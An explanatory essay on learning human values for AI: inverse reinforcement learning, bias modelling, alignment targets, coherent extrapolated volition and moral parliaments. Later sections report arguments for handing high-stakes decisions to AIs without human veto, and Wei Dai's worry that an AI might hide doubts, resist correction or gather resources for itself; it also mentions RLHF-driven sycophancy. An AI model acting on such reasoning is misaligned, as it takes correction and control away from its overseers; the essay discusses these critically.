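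People often prefer sound arguments, and a model that learns to please careful readers may become more careful itself. But people can check some answers better than others. When a model writes a program, developers can run it and reward the model only if the program works. They have no such test for an argument that abortion is wrong, so training relies more on people's approval in ethics than in programming.

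Some evidence suggests that people are easy to influence on moral questions. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that the chatbot's advice affected people's judgments even though it gave different advice on the same issue at different times. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and traced its biases in moral dilemmas to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. This training has several parts, so the comparison doesn't prove that human approval caused the biases. Maier told PsyPost that models are good at giving superficially compelling answers, but that this doesn't make their advice sound.

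A more persuasive model could make the problem worse, because people would approve of its mistakes more often. Developers could get some idea of the danger by planting errors in well-written moral arguments and counting how many raters catch. They could plant a false statistic or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but to plant a false moral premise, they would first have to know which moral premises are false.

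## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

An AI that learns from people's approval can learn to persuade them instead of helping them. An alternative is to have it learn from what people do. Someone who gets up at five every morning to swim probably cares about swimming, even if she says otherwise in a survey. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, a program observes a person's choices and infers which goals would explain them.

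Programs of this kind usually assume that people choose what is best by their own values, apart from random slips. But many human errors are systematic. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that took his behaviour at face value might infer that he wanted to lose sleep and then miss the deadline. We would say he underestimated how long the work would take, as people usually do.

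### Cake, fruit and planners

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores how much she wants each thing, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes her good sense, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

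Suppose a woman can have cake or fruit after lunch every day, and she always takes the cake. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit:

| What she wants (*R*) | How she chooses (*p*) | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cake (cake 1, fruit −1) | Takes what she wants most | Cake |
| Fruit (cake −1, fruit 1) | Takes what she wants least | Cake |
| Neither (cake 0, fruit 0) | Takes cake out of habit, whatever she wants | Cake |

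Someone on a diet who gives in to temptation every day behaves just like the planner in the middle row, odd as that planner sounds. Watching another thousand lunches wouldn't show which of the three pairs is right, because all three predict cake every time.

Seeing more of her behaviour would not settle the question. If she also bought diet books and asked her husband to hide the biscuits, most people would conclude that she wants to eat fruit and keeps failing. But the same behaviour fits a woman who wants cake and enjoys both reading diet books and hunting for biscuits. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so even a superintelligence could learn nothing more by watching her.

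Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything at all.

This matters if an AI has to order her dessert. In the table, the wrong dish leaves her 2 points worse off than the right one. An AI that always orders cake could leave her 2 points worse off every time, and one that tosses a coin leaves her 1 point worse off on average. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever an AI does, there are possible wants for which the person's loss is at least half the largest the AI could have caused.

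### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists have a similar problem, since many theories fit any set of observations, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. "She wants cake" seems simpler than "she wants fruit and always takes what she wants least". Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that a preference for simplicity isn't enough. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and their argument goes roughly like this:

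1. Take any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits her behaviour π. Applying *p* to *R* gives π, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for π. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A short addition to a program for π gives a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. Combined with a reward of 0 for everything, it describes a person who wants nothing.
3. Another short addition gives a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Combined with a planner that always picks the highest reward, it describes a person who never makes a mistake.
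4. If we reverse the sign of those rewards and make the planner pick the lowest, we get a person who always does what she least wants.
5. So all three of these pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.

Any of the three explanations could be true of someone's choice of desserts, but all three are absurd as explanations of everything a person does. For example, if a person never made mistakes, she would have to want to fall over whenever she slipped on ice.

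Preferring simpler accounts also fails to separate a sensible account from its opposite. Suppose a planner *p* and a reward function *R* together describe her correctly, biases included. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* treats its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the pair (−*p*, −*R*) predicts the same behaviour. This pair is almost as simple, since it adds only two minus signs, but it implies that she wants the opposite of everything she actually wants.

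The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. The result therefore holds only for languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign, as ordinary ones can. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of human bias. For instance, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

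### Looking inside, and watching people learn

The theorem is about behaviour, so an observer might do better by looking inside the person. An appendix to the 2017 version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes Alice, who is playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, but he has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence suggests that his cards are better. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she was calculating the odds or studying Bob.

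If Alice were human, we would first have to know which activity in her brain represents her chance of winning. We might learn this one day, and it would rule out many absurd explanations. But a brain scan of the woman at lunch might show both a craving for cake and a wish to be slimmer, and someone would still have to decide which one reflects what she really wants.

Changes in behaviour over time also seem to help separate values from mistakes, but using them this way assumes that people drift towards what they want. In the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong's informal account of the problem, a reader imagines a toddler who can eat a cupcake or a cricket. She tries the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, so she presumably prefers it. That inference is sensible, but the same reasoning would suggest that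 smokers prefer smoking, because they often cough at first and a year later smoke twenty a day and look relieved each time they light up. Their change in behaviour may reflect addiction instead.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer could learn under such an assumption. They first suppose that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. An observer who always guesses that the person's latest choice is the best option will then be wrong less and less often. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better that option is than the others. A man who tries every kind of film and settles on thrillers might slightly prefer them to comedies, or he might hate comedies.

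Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who never settles completely, and who ends up choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^(β*R*), where β measures how consistently he picks what he wants. If he watches three thrillers for every comedy, the difference in reward is (ln 3)/β, which is about 1.1 if β is 1 and about 0.55 if β is 2. So the observer can work out how much more he values thrillers only if it already knows how consistent he is. In both cases they assume that the person eventually learns what is good for him, so neither method could discover a mistake that he makes all his life.

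### Building in a theory of error

Another approach is to tell the program how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation. In its model, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how impatient she is. If *k* is 1 and we count in days, $100 now is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers to wait for the $110.

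Evans and colleagues applied the model to someone who walks to lunch three times, ending up at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that allowed only for random slips would infer that she prefers donuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café and sometimes gives in when she passes the donuts. They also showed similar walks to 120 people who had already seen her choose the café, and these people rated temptation highest as an explanation.

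This is how most of us would explain her lunches. But the model treats what she wants from a distance as her real preference, and what she wants at the door of the donut shop as the effect of a bias. Someone who thinks people should live more in the moment might say the opposite.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead of specifying them. If we know what someone wants in some tasks, we can see how she fails at them and assume that she fails in the same way elsewhere. They tested this on simulated people, some of them short-sighted or overconfident, who moved around a grid looking for rewards. The program inferred what each person wanted and then tried to get it for them.

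| What the program assumed | Share of the possible reward it obtained |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| People are rational apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| Some of their goals are known | 89.5% |
| No goals are known, but people are close to rational | 86.4% |
| No goals are known, and nothing about rationality | 2.6% |

We would expect the result in the last row from the theorem. The program's success depended almost entirely on the information Shah and colleagues gave it about goals or rationality. They call their findings mixed, partly because a program with an exact model of rationality did much better on people who were rational. Knowing some of people's goals helps only if they make the same mistakes in different tasks. For example, a chess player who wants to win may plan ten moves ahead but never save for retirement.

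*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin for the claim that behaviour can reveal systematic mistakes. A gambler who pays extra to bet on black after a run of red seems to have a false belief about roulette, but only if we assume he wants to win money. If he wants the thrill of betting on a colour that feels due, the bet gives him what he wants and need not be a mistake.

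### Asking people about their own mistakes

If we ask a smoker whether he wants to smoke and he says he wishes he could stop, we have some reason to treat his smoking as a mistake. But what he says is also behaviour, and he may say it only to please his wife. An observer who trusts what he says over his smoking has judged which of the two shows what he wants.

People's judgements about their own errors are also unstable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that relied on such judgements could get different answers at different times.

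### Testing for bias, and discounting it

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who learn from experience but perceive it wrongly. Suppose a man enjoys 20% of his meals at a restaurant but remembers half of the bad ones as good. He will remember enjoying 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of them. If he misremembers meals this way everywhere, he will choose restaurants exactly as a person with an accurate memory would in a town with better cooks. When Biechy and colleagues trained programs to tell such people apart using only their simulated choices, the programs did no better than chance.

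They found that an observer who can interfere is better at detecting confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes the person's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with a strong confirmation bias keeps going back. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. The same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the person believes.

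Biechy and colleagues accept that no real user would put up with 16 failures in a row, and say researchers should never fabricate outcomes. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure in the test. A man who keeps returning to a restaurant with terrible food may be biased, or he may be going to see a waitress he loves.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for correcting for bias when training a language model on people's choices between answers. The reward model's formula multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores by β, which again measures how consistently people pick what they want. Another language model estimates how likely it is that a bias influenced each choice. If the estimate is high, β falls towards 0, and the choice has almost no effect on training. The method was tested on artificial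 data in which three out of four choices favoured the biased answer. The resulting model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with under 2% when β was the same for every choice.

The improvement depended on how often the judge spotted the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge spotted more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it spotted less than 55% of the time. The test questions also had answers that counted as correct. One famous bias is to think that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Nobody has a similar proof that caring more about one's compatriots than about foreigners is a bias.

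Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. Ignoring bias also has a downside. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour answers that agree with them, the reward model will favour agreement as well. Most of us would call the raters' preference a mistake to correct, but someone who uses a chatbot for company might really want to hear that he is right.

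### What people want and what is good

All of these methods require a judgement about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong call such judgements normative assumptions and describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is fair, because saying that the graduate student made a mistake is a claim about how he ought to have planned, given what he wanted, though it isn't a moral criticism. Because people agree about many such mistakes, Mindermann and Armstrong infer that humans must share some normative assumptions, which a program could start from.

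Even a perfect account of what someone wants would not show that what they want is good. If we knew Caligula's planner and reward function exactly, we would know that he wanted to torture people, and it would still be wrong to help him. We can also know that torture is wrong without knowing what the torturer wants. The theorem therefore gives a moral realist no new reason to doubt that people know what is good. It matters more on a view like Street's, where what people have reason to do depends on their own values. An observer then has to separate those values from mistakes before answering a moral question.

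People also mean more by their values than what they want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who wants to be vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu. A reward function can give a number to each outcome, but it doesn't record that one want depends on the other. If the flu died out, she would have no reason to want the vaccine, but a program that had only the numbers might keep offering it to her.

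With reasonable assumptions about bias, a program that observed Charleston in 1800 could have inferred that planters wanted cheap labour and that the enslaved people who ran away wanted to be free, but it would have needed a moral premise to decide which of them to help.

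## Choosing values for AI when the good is uncertain

A program can't get the moral premise it needs by watching people, so its designers have to supply one or tell it where to look. They may have to do this long before philosophers agree on a moral theory. Dale and Saad call the values designers might aim for "alignment targets" and sort them into four kinds.

### Four kinds of target

Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of its farms, and the system has to decide whether to keep raising pigs in crowded sheds.

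| Kind of target | Example of an instruction | What the instruction takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Do what people want | People's wants should settle the matter, and the pigs' wants shouldn't |
| Procedural | Do what a referendum decides | A vote is a fair way to decide, and the right people can vote |
| Direct normative | Cause as little suffering as possible | This is the correct moral principle |
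| Indirect normative | Do whatever the true moral theory requires | There is a true theory, the system can find it, and people should accept the result |

The kinds of target overlap. For example, what people would want if they reasoned well is a psychological target, but it is also procedural, because someone has to specify what reasoning well involves.

Most technical proposals aim at human preferences, partly because social scientists know how to measure them. Dale and Saad reply that preferences can be easy to aim at and still be the wrong target, since some people are sadists. They think the right target may depend on how powerful the system is. If an assistant can affect only its owner, it may be fine to give it the owner's preferences, but a system that could shape the future of humanity shouldn't depend on one person's whims.

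They also argue that evolutionary debunking arguments cause trouble for all four kinds of target. This is most obvious for direct normative targets. If natural selection explains why people think humans matter far more than pigs, designers should be less confident in any principle that ranks them that way. Psychological targets are affected because many people want their values to fit the evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. With a procedural target, a debunking argument could change who gets a vote. People might refuse votes to digital minds (AI systems with experiences of their own) only because our ancestors had nothing to gain by cooperating with such minds. Selection may also have shaped people's ideas about which procedures are fair.

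An indirect normative target, such as "follow the true moral theory", seems to avoid the problem because the designers don't have to trust any particular moral belief. Dale and Saad answer that this target is itself a judgement about what an AI should do, so an argument against all moral judgements would apply to it too. That is correct, but such an argument would also leave no reason to choose any other target. A narrower argument, such as one against favouring one's own species, would count against "cause as little human suffering as possible" but not against "follow the true moral theory".

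The problem remains on a stance-dependent view. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose moral truth is whatever would survive her fully informed reflection, and she would drop this belief if she learned how it evolved. Then the belief is false by that standard, and facts about evolution are evidence against it.

### The trouble with handing over a theory

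*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses a thought experiment to show the danger of specifying an AI's goals directly. An unstoppable genie gives you fifty years to choose moral principles, which it will then enforce exactly, throughout the universe and forever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating the same blissful moment. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy everybody's desires, the easiest way could be to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

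A committed hedonist could say that a universe full of tiny blissful minds would be wonderful. Muehlhauser and Helm rely on our horror at it, which doesn't prove the hedonist wrong. Their genie is also very literal, whereas today's language models usually understand that someone who asks for less suffering isn't asking for a massacre. But a system could understand this perfectly and still follow the principle it was given. Philosophers have mostly tested their theories on cases much like ordinary life, so enforcing a theory everywhere is risky even if it does well in those cases.

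Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions. This is a form of what Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a method for finding the right values instead of a list of them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would have asked for his volition, and he wants an AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole. It would have to predict what people would wish under four conditions:

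- **If they knew more.** A planter who thinks his slaves are contented would learn that they are not.
- **If they thought faster.** He might notice sooner that he would object to being a slave himself.
- **If they were more like the people they wish they were.** Fred wants to kill a man called Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but really he hates him. He also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. The AI should side with the Fred he hopes to become.
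- **If they had grown up further together.** People change one another's minds, so the AI can't just predict what each of them would think alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where the predicted wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI should also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't then fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have.

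If people's wishes turn out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. This is a reasonable response to Richard Ngo's worry that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they hear arguments, although it doesn't give those people a definite answer.

### Choosing a procedure is a moral choice

Yudkowsky writes in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the builders of a superintelligence should not impose their own values on it. He would instead combine what everyone might conclude after reflection. But the belief that builders shouldn't impose their values is a moral belief, and the details of how to combine people's conclusions depend on other moral beliefs.

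Anyone who bases an AI's values on people's wishes has to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would count those of all humans, so pigs would matter only as far as people would care about them after reflection. A designer in Charleston in 1800 might have consulted only voters, which would have left out everyone who was enslaved. The designer also has to decide how to weigh the wishes. Giving extra weight to strong preferences helps fanatics. Requiring more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it tends to protect whatever already exists. Under that rule, the designer in Charleston would have had to decide whether abolishing slavery counted as making something happen or preventing it.

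The condition about becoming the people we wish we were is a problem too, because the consistent Caligula may wish he were even crueller. Yudkowsky wants people's own wishes to determine how the AI should predict their wishes. That helps, but the AI needs some initial rules for finding out what those wishes are, and its designers have to write those rules.

The proposal can still be useful despite these problems, because choosing a fair procedure takes much less moral knowledge than choosing a complete theory. Someone with no idea whether world A is better than world Z can still know that it is wrong to consult slaveholders and ignore slaves. The practical obstacles may be worse, since even separating what people want from their mistakes requires assumptions that we can't get from observing their behaviour. Nobody knows how to predict what billions of people would think after years of argument,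 either.

### Telling an AI to do what is right

Bostrom's alternative, which he calls moral rightness, is to tell a superintelligence to do what is morally right and let it work out what that is. People wouldn't need to know the answer, because they would rely on the superintelligence's greater ability. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's book, explains that if the AI found no suitable moral truths, it would follow humanity's extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

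Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out the theory that when people ask what is right, they are asking what they would decide if they knew more and had improved in other such ways. If so, an AI that does what is right will also do what people would want after such improvement, and the two proposals are equivalent. On most realist views the two can differ, and a perfectly moral AI might even replace us with something that gets more enjoyment from the same resources.

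To reduce that danger, Bostrom also considers an AI that rules out every morally impermissible action and then picks the remaining action people would prefer after reflection. This works well if morality usually leaves several options open. If strict utilitarianism is true, however, only the best action is permissible, so the danger remains.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has adopted a similar order of priorities. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will be good by the standards of a true, universal ethics, if one exists. If not, it wants Claude to follow whatever consensus would emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus, it wants Claude to follow the ideals in Anthropic's document, such as honesty and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine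 them.

To use a list like this, an AI has to decide whether there is a true ethics, which philosophers have failed to settle. If the AI overlooks a moral truth, it will still do roughly what thoughtful people want, so the worse mistake may be to imagine one, which could lead it to override them all. Bentham's Bulldog told Forethought's podcast that he leans towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good, though he expects that people would want the same thing after reflection. If he is right about that, there is little to lose by aiming at what people would want after reflection.

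### Acting on two theories at once

A designer who can't tell which moral theory is true still has to decide about the pigs. Suppose she gives 60% credence to a theory on which pigs hardly matter, so keeping the sheds open (option X) is better than closing them (option Y) by 1 unit. She gives the other 40% to a theory on which closing them is better by 10 units.

One rule, known as My Favourite Theory, says to follow whichever theory you find most likely. She would choose X. Another rule treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximises expected value. The expected advantage of X over Y is

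0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4,

so she would choose Y. People reason like this when they take an umbrella because there is a 40% chance of rain. It probably won't rain, but getting soaked is much worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing.

My Favourite Theory ignores how much is at stake. Suppose two ways of heating the sheds are equally good on her favourite theory, but the second is better on every other theory she takes seriously. The rule still lets her pick the first, even though it isn't better on any theory. The rule's verdict also depends on how she counts theories. If the 60% is really two theories at 30% each, with the same implications for pigs but different ones for fish, the 40% theory becomes her favourite and the rule requires her to close the sheds.

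Expected value has a problem of its own, because it assumes that a unit means the same thing on both theories. Suppose a unit on the second theory is worth *k* units on the first. Then expected value favours Y only if

0.4 × 10*k* > 0.6, or *k* > 0.15.

Nobody knows how to find *k*. She could rescale each theory so that the gap between its best and worst options was the same, but with only two options, that makes the stakes equal, so she would always follow the likelier theory. She would also have to guard against unlikely theories with enormous stakes. A theory with a probability of one in a thousand, on which X was better by 10,000 units, would add 10 to the total and reverse her decision.

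Some philosophers, called externalists, reject both rules because they think that what a person should do doesn't depend on her moral beliefs or her evidence for them. They would say that the planter's son should have freed his slaves however convincing he found the case for keeping them. That seems right about him, but it doesn't help a designer find out whether she is making a similar mistake.

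### Parliaments of theories and of machines

A moral parliament avoids comparing the theories' units of value. Each theory gets seats in proportion to its probability, here 60 and 40, and the delegates bargain with each other. If the majority won every vote, the 60 delegates would never need to bargain, so this version has a randomly drawn delegate settle each issue unless all the delegates agree on a deal.

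Suppose there is a second issue, on which the first theory rates V above W by 10 and the second rates W above V by 1. Each side can give way on the issue that matters less to it. The table shows each side's expected gain compared with losing on both issues.

| | First theory (60 seats) | Second theory (40 seats) |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.6 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4 |
| Deal: close the sheds (Y) and choose V | 10 | 10 |

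The deal scores better under both theories, and each column uses only its own theory's units. But the outcome depends on which issues are negotiated together and what happens if the talks fail. Someone has to set those rules, and the choice may favour one theory over another.

Dale and Saad favour a different sort of parliament, whose members are AI systems with different outlooks. Only the parliament as a whole has any power, and it can act only when most or all of its members agree. They worry that a single powerful AI might read a debunking argument and give up values it ought to keep. Members who think in different ways would probably fall for different arguments, so a bad argument would probably not persuade enough of them for the parliament to act. People could correct most of the parliament's mistakes later, by replacing members if necessary.

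One proposed test of a moral parliament would use three copies of GPT-4 as its members, one trained to respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a believer in common-sense morality. Researchers would give the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

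If each member independently had a 10% chance of voting for the killing, all three would vote for it only once in a thousand tries. If they shared the same weakness, it could be once in ten. Three copies of the same model seem likely to share weaknesses, so the members should have different training as well as different instructions. Dale and Saad accept that the approach is a poor fit where doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway. It protects bad arrangements as well as good ones. A parliament in Charleston that could act only unanimously would have kept slavery for as long as one member supported it.

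Bentham's Bulldog recommends a parliament of theories if there turn out to be no moral facts. Each theory would get a share of seats equal to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. In his example, 50% of the seats go to the view that total wellbeing is what counts, 30% to the view that there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% to the view that a new life makes the world better only if it is happy enough. He guesses that a world run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steered would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. These guesses explain why he prefers the compromise to leaving the world unsteered.

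### Whether to hand over the decisions

Humanity's record of moral error is only one of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for wanting AIs to make most high-stakes decisions eventually. Developers can train an AI to be virtuous, whereas natural selection didn't select people for virtue. AIs may also be much cleverer than people, and some decisions may have to be made faster than people can make them. He expects people to ignore advice they dislike, since few of those who conclude that eating meat is wrong give it up. Letting humans veto the AIs' decisions would be like letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

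He wouldn't hand over today. The AIs would first have to meet these conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that they aren't scheming, either from how they behave when they could get away with something or from research on their inner workings.
2. They are good at philosophy and willing to reach moral views that people don't hold.
3. They don't want to fix their current values permanently.
4. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he thinks isn't yet true of any model.
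5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question.
6. They have done well with lower stakes, for example by running a company, and people have spent some time making high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

The second condition is the hardest to check because of the calibration problem. Philosophers can spot bad arguments, but handing decisions to an AI makes a difference mainly when it would choose something that people would reject. Bentham's Bulldog says that once we were sure of the AI's philosophical ability, we could ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true. But we would still need a way to become sure of that ability.

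Even a trustworthy AI might not stay that way. A company that can retrain a system could make it virtuous, wait until governments had given it authority, and then change its values. To guard against power grabs, Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project to build the AIs, or a rule that leading models from rival companies must all agree on a plan. Either is better than trusting one company, but rival models trained on much the same text may agree for bad reasons. He also thinks the handoff of power to AI could happen gradually, as digital minds gained political rights and came to outnumber people. In that case, anyone who could copy digital minds could create more voters.

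Many people would object to being ruled by even a wise and incorruptible AI, because they never agreed to obey it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that voters already hand power to representatives, and that few people mind that children can't vote. He also thinks most minds in the future will be digital, perhaps by an enormous margin, and that people left in charge might neglect or mistreat them. If so, leaving humans in power could exclude many more beings than it includes. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system and let the AIs govern the rest of the universe.

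The comparison with elected representatives is weak because voters can remove them. Slaveholders also claimed to know what was good for the people they ruled. They were wrong, and they could go on being wrong partly because those people had no power to refuse. Consent is partly a way to catch such mistakes. But this doesn't show that humans should rule digital minds without those minds' consent, so the objection supports sharing power more clearly than it supports humans keeping all of it.

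Bentham's Bulldog also argues that we have reason to follow moral conclusions we would reach after reflection. If you are about to drink something you don't know is poisoned, you have a reason not to, because you would refuse it if you knew. But learning about the poison wouldn't change your underlying desire to stay alive. Learning that the true morality gives no weight to friendship might change what you want for its own sake, and it is less obvious that you have a reason to want that change now.

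### When alignment training discourages doubt

The proposal to hand over power requires AIs that are both aligned and good at philosophy. The computer engineer Wei Dai had hoped for the same combination, but he now worries that training for alignment may damage an AI's philosophy. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about what values are.
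2. On some views that deserve to be taken seriously, an AI shouldn't always serve human wishes. If moral realism is true, for example, those wishes may conflict with what is right.
3. So an AI that reasons well can't be certain that it should always serve human wishes.
4. Developers who train an AI to be completely committed to human wishes will penalise this doubt and the reasoning that leads to it.

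The AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, because that belief fits best with unconditional service. It might admit uncertainty in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Dale and Saad give a similar example of a child with a strict religious upbringing who starts to have doubts but does not pursue them until she is old enough to leave home.

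Dai sees the same conflict in training an AI to accept correction. People are often wrong about important matters, so a wiser AI would often have to accept corrections it had good reason to think were mistaken.

The third step doesn't have to lead to disobedience. A judge may doubt that a law is just and still apply it, because she thinks a country where judges follow their own moral theories would be worse. An AI could similarly think that humans might be wrong about pigs, say so, and still leave the decision to them while nobody can check which of them is right. Developers could reward it for saying so, but they would have to distinguish honest doubt from the beginnings of disobedience, and Dai worries that ordinary training won't do this.

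Dai gives an argument, not an experiment, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be. He thinks that people who are uncertain about morality should gather useful resources, avoid possible catastrophes and wait until they know more. But an AI that reasoned the same way might gather resources for itself in case its moral conclusions later differed from ours, which would be dangerous even if its doubts were sensible.

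### Keeping options open

Lock-in means fixing one set of values so firmly that later correction becomes very unlikely. Almost everyone in this dispute wants to avoid it. The AI Yudkowsky proposes would leave options open where humanity's future choices are hard to predict. Dale and Saad compare our civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who most needs to avoid mistakes she can't recover from.

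People disagree about whether handing power to AIs would be a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog points out that leaving humans in charge can also be irreversible, because humans have kept harmful institutions for a very long time. If the handoff came early, he would want people to have a legal way to take power back, something like a constitutional convention.

The risks of handing power to AIs too early and too late aren't quite equal, because handing it over is harder to reverse. People who keep power this year can still hand it over next year, if they survive and nobody seizes it first. Once AIs are far more capable and run the army and the power stations, a law that lets people take back control works only if the AIs obey it. This is a good reason to hand over small decisions first, such as how to run one farm, and to keep the ability to switch the system off, but a weaker reason never to hand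 over larger ones.

Another argument against simply waiting, from Bentham's Bulldog, is that if nobody locks in current values, they will drift, and the ones that spread best will become dominant whether or not they are good. But people can have some influence on the drift while locking in very little. For instance, they could protect free speech, elections and the right to repeal old laws, and leave the rest to argument. This isn't neutral, because it still fixes some values in place, but it is much less risky than fixing a view about the moral status of pigs or population ethics.

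Delay also has victims. Britain banned slavery in 1833, 46 years after the campaign of 1787, and the people enslaved in the meantime suffered for its caution. If factory farming is a catastrophe, pigs are suffering for our caution now. Keeping options open is a good reason to avoid actions that can't be undone, but a weak reason to keep factory farms running, since a government that closed them could open them again.

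### If moral scepticism is true

Some of these proposals depend on moral knowledge more than others. A sceptic may believe that there are no moral truths, as error theorists do, or that moral truths exist but nobody can know them.

If there are no moral truths, a direct normative target can't be correct, though designers could still choose one because they like it. An AI told to do what is right would have to use its fallback, provided it recognised that there were no moral truths to find. If moral truths existed but nobody could know them, the AI might search forever, so the fallback should also cover a failed search.

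Coherent extrapolated volition is less affected, because there would still be facts about what people would want if they knew more. The designers would lose the moral reason for including everyone, but they might do so anyway because they cared about other people or feared a fight with those they left out. A parliament could still help people with different values reach a bargain. Its seats would then depend on how many people held each view, or how much power they had, since no view would be more likely to be true than another.

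The expected value rule isn't sensitive to partial scepticism. Suppose the designer becomes 90% confident of error theory and divides the remaining 10% as before, giving 6% to the theory that favours the sheds and 4% to the theory that opposes them. If nothing matters, her choice makes no moral difference, so error theory adds nothing to either side. The expected advantage of X is

0.06 × 1 − 0.04 × 10 = −0.34,

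and she should still choose Y. Only complete certainty that there are no moral truths would bring the total to zero. If she thinks there are truths but has no idea what they are, she can't make the calculation, because she has nothing to base her percentages on.

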